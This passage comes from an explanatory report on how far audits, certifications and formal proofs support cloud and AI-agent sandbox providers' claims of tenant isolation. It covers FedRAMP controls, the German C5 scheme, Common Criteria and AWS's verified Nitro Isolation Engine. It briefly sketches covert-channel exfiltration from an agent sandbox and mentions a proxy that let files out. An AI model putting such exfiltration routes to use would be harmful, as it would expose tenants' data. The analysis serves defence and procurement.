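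ITU's *Cloud computing*, a collection from the United Nations telecommunications agency, reprints the 2015 version of the same control. Under that version, providers should enforce "appropriate logical segregation" of customers' data, applications, operating systems, storage and networks. The control does not define "appropriate" or recommend one kind of barrier over another. Providers should also "consider the risks" of running software that customers supply, and agent platforms run such software constantly.

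The 2015 edition had a separate control on hardening virtual machines. Its guidance, as reprinted by ITU, is to open only the necessary ports and services and to use measures such as anti-malware software and logging. The new edition has no separate control with this title. Cloudaware's *ISO/IEC 27017:2026* (2026), a guide from a cloud-management company, explains that several of the old cloud topics now come under general controls. The change matters little for agents, because such hardening mainly protects a virtual machine from outsiders, and an agent with administrator rights inside the machine could undo much of it.

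ISO/IEC 27017 is guidance, and providers decide how much of it to use. Its final draft, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, bases that choice on a risk assessment and any legal or contractual requirements. Cloudaware reports that ISO allows certification only against documents that contain requirements, and that certification bodies should not issue separate certificates for ISO/IEC 27017. A provider that claims its platform is "ISO 27017 certified" should therefore be able to show an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate whose audit covered the cloud controls. The edition of ISO/IEC 27017 is also worth checking, because the compliance pages of AWS, Microsoft and Google still referred to the 2015 text in August 2026.

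The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has a more detailed catalogue called the Cloud Controls Matrix. In version 4, control IVS-06 requires providers to segment, segregate and monitor tenants' access and restrict it from other tenants. It too asks only that they do this "appropriately". The association's STAR programme publishes providers' results in a public registry. At Level 1, a provider fills in a questionnaire about its own controls. At Level 2, an outside auditor checks them, usually together with a SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 audit. A separate scheme, STAR for AI, covers AI systems. A higher level means better checking but does not indicate a stronger sandbox. Unlike most SOC 2 reports, a Level 1 entry can be read by anyone without a confidentiality agreement.

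### A standard that requires an attack

The payment card industry's data security standard, PCI DSS, is stricter. It protects card numbers, and its Appendix A1 adds requirements for providers whose customers share systems. *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Service Providers r2* (2025), a self-assessment form from the PCI Security Standards Council, includes requirement A1.1.4. Under it, providers must confirm "at least once every six months via penetration testing" that the controls separating customers are effective. This became mandatory after 31 March 2025. Version 4.0.1 was still the published version in the summer of 2026, when the council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) invited comments on a possible revision, including on the effects of AI.

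Appendix A1 names no technology either, so a provider can use containers, gVisor or microVMs. Unlike the SOC 2 criteria, it requires someone to try to cross the barrier twice a year. It also forbids the provider to enter customers' environments without authorisation, and customers to enter the provider's. Audit logs must be on by default, and only the customer concerned can review them, which overlaps with clause 7.

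According to WithPCI, an unofficial copy of the standard, the provider of a shared service must also either show its customers proof of penetration testing, which may be a redacted report, or give them prompt access to run their own tests. SOC 2 has no equivalent requirement. E2B, for example, offers its penetration test report under a confidentiality agreement and requires written consent before a customer tests anything.

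An agent platform would fit the appendix's definition of a shared service fairly well. According to the council's *To which types of service providers does PCI DSS Appendix A1 … apply?*, the appendix covers shared environments where customers manage their own environment or have administrative control over their own segment. It exempts providers that dedicate servers to a single customer, and those that run one common platform and manage all access themselves. But PCI DSS concerns payment card data, and the card brands and banks decide which providers must prove they comply. A platform whose customers only write software may never be subject to the standard.

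Even where the test applies, A1.1.4 does not specify how long the testers should work or whether they should start with administrator rights inside a sandbox. An assessor verifies the requirement by examining the latest test's results, not by repeating the test. A provider that assesses itself also does this check, and it can mark requirements as "Not Tested" and still declare that it complies with the rest, so a customer should look for the row on A1.1.4. One test every six months would also leave gaps in the specimen claim, which expires after 90 days.

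### What platforms claim on their own pages

Agent platforms often put strong claims about isolation next to their compliance badges, so readers may assume that an audit confirmed the claims. Three examples show how far SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates can support such claims.

E2B claims to give each sandbox a separate microVM, "so code from one customer cannot read or reach another's". It also includes microVM isolation among the controls that it says an auditor tested. If the auditor did test it, E2B's SOC 2 report is better evidence than a badge alone would suggest, because it should describe how the auditor checked that E2B uses microVMs. But such a test, which would resemble the one at Corral, would not establish that one customer's code "cannot" reach another's. E2B acknowledges that SOC 2 does not certify a product.

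The gap is wider at Context, which sells an agent platform. Its *Security architecture* page describes isolation between agents as "total" and access to another organisation's data as "impossible by design". The page also displays SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 badges and lists 57 controls. One is called "Environment and tenant segmentation", and a few others deal with firewalls and network connections. Many of the rest concern ordinary corporate matters such as remote work and briefings for the board. None of the titles mentions microVMs, although the full report may have more detail.

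Context's platform also runs entirely in its customers' cloud accounts, and the company says it has no access to them. Its auditor would therefore have difficulty sampling the sandboxes customers use. The audit can support claims about how Context writes and releases its software, but evidence about a running sandbox would have to come from the customer's systems.

To keep organisations' data apart, Context relies partly on foreign keys, which tie each database record to an existing organisation. Foreign keys alone don't stop a faulty query from returning another organisation's records. Context's credentials for file storage last between 1 and 12 hours, so any that reached the workload could break clause 4's one-hour limit. The Trust Services Criteria set no fixed limit for an auditor to compare them with.

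Blaxel claims that an exploit inside one of its microVMs cannot reach the host or other tenants. It also claims SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001 compliance. In the same article, it advises buyers to check whether such audits cover the machines that run agents' code, but it does not say whether its own audits do. A buyer can check this by asking Blaxel for its SOC 2 system description and its ISO Statement of Applicability.

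All three companies' claims may be true. Firecracker has a good record, and Context's design, which lets a sandbox contact only one gateway, is stricter than most. But the companies' audits and certificates don't provide evidence for the words "cannot" and "impossible" in those claims.

### The auditors' case for flexibility

Auditors can reply that SOC 2 has to work for a payroll company as well as an agent platform, and that a required mechanism would soon be out of date. The AICPA tells users to consider each organisation's facts and circumstances when they apply the criteria. The criteria date from 2017 and were still in use in March 2026, as Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) AICPA 2017 Trust Services Criteria (TSC)* (2026) illustrates. AWS released Firecracker in 2018, so if the AICPA had required the best barrier it knew in 2017, it might have excluded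 a better one. A required mechanism could also encourage box-ticking, since a platform that ran Firecracker without its jailer would comply with a rule that required Firecracker.

Unlike the badge, the full report lists the controls, the tests and the exceptions. It also covers lapses that often cause strong sandboxes to fail and that a short penetration test can easily miss, such as late patches, careless changes to the proxy and former employees who still have access. The provider chooses and pays the accountant, but professional rules require the accountant to be independent, and an accountant who signs a false opinion could lose their licence.

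These are good reasons not to require a particular mechanism, but a standard can leave the mechanism open and still require a test of the barrier, as PCI DSS does. A platform could close much of this gap within SOC 2 by adopting a stricter control of its own, under which outside testers with administrator rights in one sandbox try every six months to read another tenant's data and to run code on the host. The accountant could then check that the tests took place and had the right target, and that the platform fixed the problems they found. If the platform also wrote clauses 1 and 2 into its service commitments, the accountant would have to judge its controls against them.

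## What do government cloud schemes require?

Governments that buy cloud services run their own approval schemes, some of which address isolation more directly than SOC 2 does. FedRAMP, the US scheme for cloud services that federal agencies use, has controls on shared memory, process isolation and outbound traffic. By November 2026 it had certified a platform built to run agents. But providers can meet its controls with barriers of very different strength. In April 2026 Germany published new criteria on separating customers, which become compulsory for audits that start in June 2027 or later.

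### The American controls on isolation

FedRAMP takes its controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A companion document, SP 800-53B, sorts the controls into low, moderate and high baselines, but cloud providers must follow FedRAMP's own lists. FedRAMP (2026) publishes one list each for certificate classes B, C and D, which correspond to low, moderate and high. In the table, a number in brackets marks an enhancement to the basic control.

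| Control | What it requires | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| SC-3 Security function isolation | Keep the software that enforces security apart from everything else | D |
| SC-4 Information in shared system resources | Stop data passing between users through memory or storage they share | C, D |
| SC-7 Boundary protection | Monitor and control traffic at the system's boundaries | B, C, D |
| SC-7(5) Deny by default | Block all traffic except what someone has approved | C, D |
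| SC-7(8) Authenticated proxy servers | Send chosen outbound traffic through a proxy | C, D |
| SC-7(10) Prevent exfiltration | Stop data leaving without permission | D |
| SC-7(20) Dynamic isolation | Be able to cut off a component while the system runs | D |
| SC-7(21) Isolation of system components | Put barriers around chosen components | D |
| SC-31 Covert channel analysis | Look for hidden ways to pass data | None |
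| SC-39 Process isolation | Run each process in its own domain | B, C, D |
| SC-44 Detonation chambers | Have an isolated place to run suspicious code | None |

Any modern operating system meets SC-39 without a sandbox by giving each process its own memory addresses, so two tenants' containers on one shared kernel would pass. SC-4 is stricter because it requires a platform to clear the memory and disk space released by one tenant's sandbox before another tenant can use it. In Class D, SC-3 should also keep an agent with administrator rights away from the egress proxy.

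No class includes SC-31, which would require the provider to look for covert channels and estimate how much data each could carry. Such channels matter for agents. Suppose an agent has no network access, but an attacker has rented a sandbox on the same machine. Malicious code in the agent's sandbox could send out source code by making the processor busy and idle in a pattern that the attacker's code reads as ones and zeros. The source code would not pass through the egress proxy.

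NIST's control SC-44 describes something very like an agent sandbox, but NIST intended it for organisations that want to open suspicious email attachments safely. FedRAMP doesn't require anyone to implement it.

Many controls also contain blanks, and FedRAMP makes providers fill them all in, following its guidance. SC-7(21), for example, applies to the components that the organisation names. Corral, the invented sandbox provider, could name its billing database and leave out its customers' sandboxes. It could similarly apply "deny by default" to its own management network and treat a sandbox's open internet access as the customer's choice. An assessor might object, but customers would have to read Corral's security records to find out.

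Unlike SOC 2, FedRAMP requires penetration testing in all three classes. Classes C and D also require independent testers and red-team exercises, in which the testers imitate a real adversary. The control doesn't name a target, but in its 2022 guidance FedRAMP told testers to try to get from one tenant to another and from a tenant into the provider's management systems. If testers did this from inside a sandbox, their results would be direct evidence for clauses 1 and 2 of the specimen claim.

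### FedRAMP after the Consolidated Rules for 2026

In June 2026, FedRAMP combined its requirements in the Consolidated Rules for 2026. It now issues a "certification" instead of an "authorization". Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* explains that the old term was easy to confuse with an Authorization to Operate, an agency's own approval of a service.

The rules also replaced the Low, Moderate and High levels with Classes B, C and D, and added a Class A for providers that plan to move up. A provider can enter Class A with a SOC 2 Type II report from the past 12 months if it also explains how it meets seven security indicators and some reporting rules. FedRAMP does not require an independent check of the application. Corral could therefore apply with the audit report described in the previous section, although nobody had run hostile code in its sandboxes.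 Providers in the other three classes need an independent assessment from the previous three months.

FedRAMP's marketplace describes the class as "reflecting documentation and ongoing reporting requirements". A higher class therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger sandbox, although it does come with a longer list of controls.

Providers can take one of two routes, Rev5 or the newer 20x. Under Rev5, they record how they meet each control on the NIST-based list. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), by an engineer who led several submissions to the 20x pilot, reports that the resulting security plans often ran to 800 or 1,000 pages. 20x replaces the list with Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of what should be true of the service. Providers support each indicator largely with automated checks, at least two in Class C and four in Class D.

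The transition runs until the middle of 2027. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) schedules 20x applications to open on 3 August 2026 for Class A and on 31 August for Classes B and C. The new rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, though existing certificate holders have until their first assessment after that date to comply with many of them. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027.

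FedRAMP announced the first full 20x certification in Class C on 2 November 2026. By then, it had only asked for comments on the requirements for a Class D pilot. Providers that apply for certification of a new agent platform after June 2027 will have to use 20x, so the wording of its indicators will determine what they must prove about isolation.

### What the Key Security Indicators ask

Three of the indicators come closest to addressing isolation. They apply to a provider's "machine-based information resources", in effect its servers, networks and software. The quotations are from FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), and the evidence is what Corral might supply.

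| Indicator | Current wording | Possible evidence from Corral |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting Network Traffic | Resources are "appropriately configured to limit inbound and outbound network traffic" | A script reads the firewall rules on every host and reports any connection that Corral has not approved |
| Minimizing Attack Surface | Resources have "a minimal attack surface", and "lateral movement is minimized if compromised" | A scanner compares open ports and installed software with an approved list, and a test program tries to connect from one host to others |
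| Using Logical Networking | Providers use network features "to enforce traffic flow controls" | A program compares the networks in Corral's deployment files with those actually running |

This resembles the evidence in the 2025 pilot, which Teuscher says came mostly from automated queries and appeared on live dashboards. One of his examples is the state file in which Terraform, a tool for creating cloud infrastructure, records what it has created.

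Corral could pass all these checks even if every sandbox had open internet access, as long as Corral had approved that setting. The checks would also show little about whether a microVM could contain an attacker, since they cover the hosts and networks around it.

The wording has become less absolute since the pilot. Teuscher quotes the earlier indicator on traffic as "Configure ALL information resources to limit inbound and outbound traffic". The current indicator improves on this by requiring continuing review, but its use of "appropriately" leaves more to the provider's judgement.

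The three indicators don't mention tenants. The closest term they use is "lateral movement", which means an intruder's progress from one compromised machine to others. An assessor could reasonably count an escape from one tenant's sandbox into another's as lateral movement, but could also look only at movement between Corral's servers.

In October 2026 FedRAMP added cross-references from the indicators to more NIST controls. The indicator on network traffic now refers to the enhancements on exfiltration and component isolation, and the one on logical networking refers to SC-4. Process isolation appears mainly under access management, where one indicator requires that "each user or device can only access the resources they need". The references help an assessor interpret the indicators, but only Rev5 providers have to record how they meet each control.

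The indicators on architecture, access and monitoring also set no limits on what a customer's agent may do. Some of FedRAMP's other indicators overlap with the specimen claim:

- Clause 4, on credentials: providers must automate the "regular rotation" of keys and other secrets, but a key could still work for longer than an hour.
- Clause 5, on the operator: staff should get privileges only when they need them. This makes it less likely that an employee reads a workload but doesn't make it impossible.
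- Clause 6, on stopping a workload: providers must disable or secure privileged accounts after suspicious activity. The indicator gives no deadline, and a runaway sandbox may not have such an account.
- Clause 7, on logs: providers need "centralized, tamper-resistant logging". This would support the clause if the logs included each sandbox's network requests.

How thoroughly assessors should test is also uncertain. FedRAMP wants them to check providers' explanations "through independent research and technical review". But when FedRAMP (2026) reviewed the second phase of its pilot, which ended in March 2026, it found that assessors had been unsure how deep and broad their testing needed to be.

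The same review praises the flexible approach for freeing security teams from "checkbox compliance and performative security". The praise is fair. Corral could write an hourly check that starts two sandboxes, runs attack code in one and tries to read a file in the other, which would give far better evidence than a yearly inspection of its settings. But a competitor that only scanned its firewall rules could receive the same class of certificate.

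### When a sandbox falls inside the certificate

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires providers to include every resource that is likely to handle federal customers' data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. If a federal agency ran a coding agent on Corral, the assessment would have to cover the sandbox, its host and the egress proxy. It would also have to cover Corral's sandboxes with graphics processors if agencies used them, although Corral left these out of its SOC 2 audit.

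Providers still apply the test themselves. Schellman, an audit firm, says the 2026 rules give the provider authority over scope. Corral could keep federal customers on separate machines and have only those machines assessed, so the certificate may not cover the machines a commercial customer uses.

Providers must also explain how they use other companies' services and how they reduce the resulting risk to federal data. Dreadnode runs its agents in E2B's sandboxes, so if it applied for a certificate, it would have to do this for E2B. The rule doesn't by itself require E2B to hold a certificate. Since 2 November 2026, FedRAMP's marketplace has listed each product's outside services and separated the certified ones from the rest. Buyers can therefore check whether the company that maintains the barrier is certified.

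FedRAMP does not cover software that customers install on their own systems, unless the provider shares responsibility for running it. It gives "agents" as a typical example of such software. The word probably refers to conventional background programs, such as those that monitor a computer, but the rule would also apply to an AI coding agent that an official installs on a laptop. The cloud service that runs the model could therefore be certified while the sandbox on the laptop was not.

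### Agent products with certificates

AWS's AgentCore is the clearest example of a certified agent platform. AWS's list of certified services, dated 11 November 2026, includes it in Classes C and D. The list also includes Kiro, a coding agent. AWS (2026) announced Kiro's approval at the High level in June. The Class D certificate covers GovCloud, AWS's separate regions for government work, and the Class C certificate covers its eastern and western US regions. If the company with the overnight coding agent ran the job in Europe, neither certificate would cover it.

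AWS's Class D certificate must be under Rev5, since 20x is not yet open to that class. AWS therefore has to account for all the Class D controls in the first table, including SC-3 and SC-4. This makes the certificate better evidence for AgentCore than a SOC 2 badge, but it does not establish everything AWS says about the product. AWS (2026) promises "complete session isolation", and AWS claims in a newsletter that this isolation prevents "cross-tenant interference and data leakage". The public list has only a tick for each service, so a customer cannot tell from it whether an assessor tried to cross the barrier between sessions.

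A tick can also cover features that no assessor has examined yet. AWS treats a listed service's generally available features as in scope unless it specifically excludes them, and has them tested "at the next opportunity for assessment". AgentCore's tick could therefore cover the "runtime instances" in which several agents share a directory before anyone had tested them for FedRAMP.

OpenAI's certified product is narrower than its commercial one. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API had achieved 20x Moderate, the level now called Class C. 20x was still a pilot then, and the first full certification in that class came more than six months later. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* explains that the web version supports only Chat mode, with Work mode "coming soon". Its web search uses stored pages instead of live sites, which removes one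 route by which data could leave. Developers can use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from the command line, but only in one exact version and with a configuration file they must not modify. This precision lets customers know which configuration OpenAI supports for FedRAMP.

The maker of Devin, another coding agent, has also started with software for the customer's own machine rather than its cloud agent, where isolation between tenants matters most. According to Devin Docs, the desktop and command-line products were available to federal customers in the summer of 2026, while the cloud agent was only "slated for" approval at the High level later that year.

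### Germany, France and the European Union

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) first published its scheme, the Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5), in 2016, according to BSI's *Criteria catalogue C5*. An independent auditor examines the provider's controls and writes a Type 1 or Type 2 report, much as in SOC 2. C5 has basic and additional criteria instead of FedRAMP's classes. AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, for example, has a Type 1 report covering both sets, according to heise online's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud receives first compliance certifications*.

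The 2020 edition already required providers to separate customers' data on shared machines, using a documented approach based on a risk analysis. Like the ISO standards, it let the provider choose the barrier. The 2026 edition has 168 criteria, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, lists new ones on client separation, containers and confidential computing. These subjects correspond to clauses 1, 2 and 5. Clause 5 is otherwise poorly covered, and FedRAMP's lists have no control specifically for confidential computing.

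The new edition applies to every C5 audit that begins on or after 1 June 2027. Until then, a provider's current C5 report may not cover the new criteria, so customers should check the report's edition as well as its type.

They should also check who did the assessment. In a copy from May 2026, AWS's *Compliance validation for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* reported that AgentCore aligned with C5 and about twenty other programmes, based on AWS's internal assessment. AWS had an auditor's Type 2 report on 183 of its services at that point, but outside auditors had yet to test AgentCore and were due to do so in the next audit cycles.

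France's SecNumCloud is a single-level qualification from ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. Version 3.2, from 2022, requires "appropriate" partitioning between customers and between the service and the provider's other systems. It also requires providers to separate network traffic, including by customer. SecNumCloud is best known for limiting ownership by companies from outside the EU, which makes it harder for a foreign court to compel the operator to hand over a workload. These limits don't stop an employee with administrator rights from reading the workload, so they don't establish clause 5.

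The EU's planned cloud scheme, EUCS, would offer certificates that every member state recognises. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a first draft in 2020 with three levels, called basic, substantial and high. Member states then disagreed for years over whether the highest level should include ownership rules like France's. Providers cannot yet obtain an EUCS certificate.

C5 gives some indication of what EUCS might require. Digital Policy Alert reports that the EU drafters derived the substantial level from C5:2020, and that the BSI then aligned C5:2026 with that level. heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* calls C5:2026 a German interpretation of the EU scheme. Preparing a platform for C5:2026 would therefore cover much of the preparation for EUCS at the substantial level, unless the final text changes.

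| Scheme | Requirement on isolation | Evidence | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP Rev5, Classes B to D | Process isolation in every class, shared resources from C, exfiltration and component isolation in D | Record of each control, assessment and penetration test | Independent assessor recognised by FedRAMP |
| FedRAMP 20x, Classes B and C | Limited traffic, small attack surface, little lateral movement | Largely automated checks, plus an assessment | Independent assessor recognised by FedRAMP |
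| C5 | Separation of customers' data, with new criteria on client separation, containers and confidential computing in the 2026 edition | Type 1 or Type 2 audit report | Independent auditor |
| SecNumCloud | "Appropriate" partitioning between customers | Evaluation of the service | Approved evaluation body, then ANSSI |
| EUCS (planned) | Similar to C5 at the substantial level | Certificate | Not yet operating |

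## Can the isolation boundary itself be evaluated or proved?

FedRAMP and C5 assess a whole cloud service, and the barrier between tenants is one of many items they cover. Laboratories can also evaluate the barrier as a product, and mathematicians can prove properties of its code. AWS has gone furthest with proof. Since June 2026, some of its machines have run a small component that, according to AWS's proof, keeps virtual machines apart under stated assumptions. The proof is stronger evidence for clause 1 of the specimen claim than an audit report or an ISO certificate, but it does not yet cover all of the component, and many agent sandboxes rely on a different barrier.

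### How Common Criteria evaluates a product

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. A licensed laboratory examines the product, and a national body issues the certificate. The table explains the main terms and shows how they would apply if Corral, the fictional sandbox provider, submitted its virtual machine software for evaluation.

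| Term | Meaning | Corral's case |
|---|---|---|
| Protection profile | Threats, assumptions and requirements for a whole type of product | A government's profile for virtualisation software |
| Security target | The maker's statement of what its own product does and which requirements it meets | "Release 12 prevents one virtual machine from reading another's memory" |
| Evaluated configuration | The exact version, hardware and settings that the laboratory examined | Release 12 on one model of server, with optional features off |
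| Assurance level | How thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, from 1 to 7 | Level 4 |

A security target therefore contains much of what a checkable claim needs, including the boundary, the adversary and the assumptions. At level 1, the laboratory mainly compares the product's functions with its documentation. At level 4, it also studies the design and some of the source code. At level 7, the developer must describe the design mathematically and prove that it meets the security policy.

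As with FedRAMP's classes, a higher level does not guarantee a stronger barrier, because a product could reach a high level with a security target that leaves out separation between tenants. Buyers should read the security target before they look at the level.

A certificate applies only to the version that the laboratory examined, which is awkward for a cloud platform like Corral that patches its hosts every few weeks. The certification body can extend the certificate to cover minor changes after a review, but larger changes need a new evaluation. Corral could keep its certificate by delaying a patch to stay within the evaluated configuration, but this would make its sandboxes less safe.

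### What the virtualisation profile tests

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US scheme, has a protection profile for virtualisation systems. Version 1.1, from 2021, prescribes specific requirements and checks instead of asking makers to choose one of the seven levels.

The product must by default prevent virtual machines from sharing data. The maker lists every channel through which they could exchange data, such as a virtual network. The evaluator then creates two virtual machines and tries to send data between them through each channel, first with the channel off and then with it on. This test would catch a control that fails to turn a channel on or off, but not a flaw in the monitor's code that opened a channel missing from the list.

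The profile addresses such flaws less directly. It requires the product to clear memory before giving it to another virtual machine and to check the values that a guest passes to its virtual devices. Evaluators rely heavily on the maker's description to assess these requirements. They also search public sources for known vulnerabilities and test whether an attacker with basic skills could exploit them. The specimen claim assumes a stronger adversary, one with full control of a sandbox.

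The profile's assumption about covert channels is particularly unsuitable for agents. The profile assumes that, if the product has such channels, the virtual machines are trustworthy enough to make the risk acceptable. That may be reasonable for a ministry that runs its own software, but not for a platform that runs strangers' unreviewed code.

### An earlier attempt at very high assurance

The US government once tried to set a much higher standard for separation kernels. A separation kernel is a minimal piece of system software that divides a computer into isolated compartments and leaves decisions about their use to other software. John Rushby coined the term in 1981, according to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, which describes AWS's own separation kernel.

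The National Security Agency (NSA) published a protection profile for separation kernels in 2007. It required formal methods, a search for covert channels and penetration testing by specialists. In 2008 a product called INTEGRITY-178B passed at an evaluation assurance level above 6, running on one specified processor card.

The NSA withdrew the profile in 2011 because it had concluded that a product's conformance alone did not give enough confidence that the larger system built around it would protect secret information. Even if a separation kernel kept two compartments apart, a badly configured program allowed to communicate with both could pass secrets between them. Claude Cowork failed in a similar way when its proxy let files out, although its virtual machine was not breached.

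### The European scheme

EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on Common Criteria, has applied since 27 February 2025, unlike EUCS, which is unfinished. It replaces the EU's separate national schemes and has two levels, substantial and high, which depend on how capable an attacker the evaluators assume. A certificate lasts up to five years, and its holder must monitor the product for new vulnerabilities.

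EUCC certifies products, so Corral could seek a certificate for its virtual machine monitor but not for the running service. Customers would still need to find out whether Corral had installed the certified version and used the evaluated settings.

### NCC Group's review of the Nitro System

A cloud provider can also commission an expert review outside any certification scheme. In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its modern virtual machines. NCC Group assessed seven claims, which Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, lists in English:

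- AWS employees have no mechanism for logging in to the host.
- Administrative interfaces cannot access customers' content on the host.
- Employees have no mechanism for accessing content in instance storage or encrypted volumes.
- Employees have no mechanism for accessing encrypted data in transit.
- Every use of an administrative interface requires authentication and authorisation.
- AWS logs every such use.
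- Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service.

NCC Group concluded that the design fully supported all seven claims. The conclusion is useful because most platforms only promise to restrict what their staff do. The reviewers found that AWS's staff can use only a fixed set of commands, none of which can reveal customers' content, and have no emergency procedure for bypassing this restriction.

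The method was more limited than the conclusion may suggest. In *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad*, the Spanish edition of the report, Redford and Kuan (2023) say they relied on interviews with AWS engineers and on AWS's documents, and did no hands-on testing or detailed code review. The hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines), the firmware, the Nitro cards and the physical security of the buildings were outside the scope. They also say they cannot vouch for AWS's information or confirm that the system AWS built matches the design.

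None of the seven claims concerns one tenant attacking another. The review is therefore relevant to clause 5 of the specimen claim, which concerns the operator, but gives almost no support to clauses 1 and 2. Even for clause 5, it covers only AWS's employees. If Corral rented machines from AWS, the review would not show whether Corral's own engineers could log in to them and read a customer's sandbox.

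The review affirmed the design behind seven claims, as AWS presented that design in early 2023. AWS has since described its findings more broadly. In the conference slides *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson (2026) writes that the review "affirmed all Nitro System security claims".

### What noninterference means

Testing can cover only some of the actions a hostile virtual machine might take. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every possible state and input of a model of the system. The proof first requires a precise definition of isolation.

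The usual definition is noninterference. Imagine two versions of the same machine that differ only in a secret. If an observer cannot tell the two versions apart before an operation, the observer must still be unable to tell them apart afterwards. The observer has then learned nothing about the secret. In symbols:

if s ≈ t and d(s, a) = d(t, a), then step(s, a) ≈ step(t, a)

Here s and t are two machine states, and s ≈ t means that the observer cannot distinguish them. The state after operation a is step(s, a), and d(s, a) is the declassified information, which the operation is allowed to release.

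Suppose the overnight coding agent runs in virtual machine A, and an attacker has rented virtual machine B on the same hardware. The attacker is the observer and can see only what is visible from B. One page of A's memory holds a secret number, which is 7 in state s and 9 in state t. The two states are otherwise identical. When A's job ends, the hypervisor gives that page to B. No information is declassified.

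| | B's view, starting from s | B's view, starting from t | Can B tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the page changes hands | Nothing on the page | Nothing on the page | No |
| Afterwards, if the system cleared the page | 0 | 0 | No |
| Afterwards, if the system did not clear it | 7 | 9 | Yes |

Clearing the page satisfies the definition, and leaving the old contents in place violates it. The definition also covers leaks in which nothing is copied. In an example from Amazon Science, a program checks a private register, a small store inside the processor, and sets a public register to 1 depending on what it finds. Someone who sees only the public register can then work out something about the private one.

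If every operation preserves indistinguishability, so does any sequence of operations, however long. An attacker therefore gains nothing by combining permitted calls in an order that no tester tried.

Declassification is necessary because some information has to leave a virtual machine. For example, a guest that asks the hypervisor to switch on another virtual processor has to reveal which one it wants. But a list of permitted releases that is too broad would weaken the theorem. If the contents of memory were on the list, the system could leak all of them and the theorem would still hold.

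This form of noninterference covers confidentiality. AWS separately proved integrity, meaning that operations on one virtual machine do not change the private state of any other.

### How AWS proved its isolation engine

AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine in December 2025 and made it generally available in June 2026 on machines with its Graviton5 processor. The hypervisor previously handled isolation along with device drivers and other functions. AWS moved the enforcement of isolation into the much smaller engine. The hypervisor still controls when to create, run or move a virtual machine, but it must call the engine to carry out any operation that touches a guest's memory or registers, and the engine checks each request.

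AWS wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. It carried out the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is software that checks each step of an argument against the rules of logic. Amazon Science describes how the argument gets from the code to noninterference:

1. Engineers write a contract for each operation, which specifies what must be true before it and what will be true after it.
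2. They prove that the Rust code fulfils the contract and always finishes.
3. They connect these contracts to a simpler description in which each operation is a single step.
4. They prove that every step in the simpler description preserves indistinguishability.

One contract covers the case where a virtual processor asks the engine to switch that same processor on. The processor must already be on to make the request, so the engine returns the error code "AlreadyOn" and changes nothing else. Even this case takes a long formula to write out, which helps explain why the models and proofs run to about 330,000 lines. They had about 260,000 when *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced the work to other researchers.

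In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi, an AWS vice president, groups the results into four properties:

- Confidentiality and integrity: no unauthorised party can read or change a guest's private data.
- Functional correctness: each verified call behaves as its specification requires.
- Absence of runtime errors: the code never fails partway through an operation.
- Memory safety: the code never reads or writes outside the memory it should use.

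AWS calls the result the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Columbia Engineering (2021) made a similar claim for SeKVM, its researchers' verified system for protecting virtual machines. Amazon Science's narrower claim, that the hypervisor is the first formally verified one deployed in a commercial cloud, is easier to defend.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers only part of what the engine does. According to Saidi, it covers the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. In a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues also list power management, some utility calls and part of the handling of memory faults and other exceptions. They say they have yet to verify the management of devices attached through PCI (the standard connection for network and storage hardware) and the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers signals from devices to guests.

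Devices are a serious omission because many of them can read and write memory without going through the processor. The chief executive of BlueRock, a security company, warns in Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure* (2026) that a compromised device driver could use this to read or change arbitrary memory. Hardware called an IOMMU can block such access if software configures it correctly. AWS's theorem covers only the verified calls, so it would still be true if a mistake in the engine's unverified device code exposed A's memory to B. Saidi says AWS will extend the proof to all major components that affect security.

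Side channels need separate evidence. A proof can rule out timing leaks only if its model of the machine includes timing, and none of AWS's four properties mentions it. In *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves*, Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues argue that ordinary hardware and operating systems isolate processes too weakly to protect secrets from malicious code on the same machine, but that suitable hardware could provide isolation against timing attacks. AWS relies on design instead. *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes its policy of limiting how far customers share critical resources. The policy may work well, but customers have only AWS's description of it, without a proof.

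The four properties don't include availability either. AWS has proved that each verified call finishes, which rules out one way for a machine to hang. But the hypervisor still controls which virtual machine runs and when. If it gave the overnight agent no processor time, the agent's data would remain confidential and intact, but the job would never finish.

Finally, Saidi says the proof assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. AWS proved properties of the source code, but the machine runs the compiler's output. The proof also uses a model of the Graviton5 processor, and a real chip could differ from it. The specimen claim already assumes that the processor works as documented, but it doesn't assume that the compiler is correct. If Corral based clause 1 on AWS's proof, it would have to add that assumption or accept responsibility for the compiler.

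### What outsiders can check

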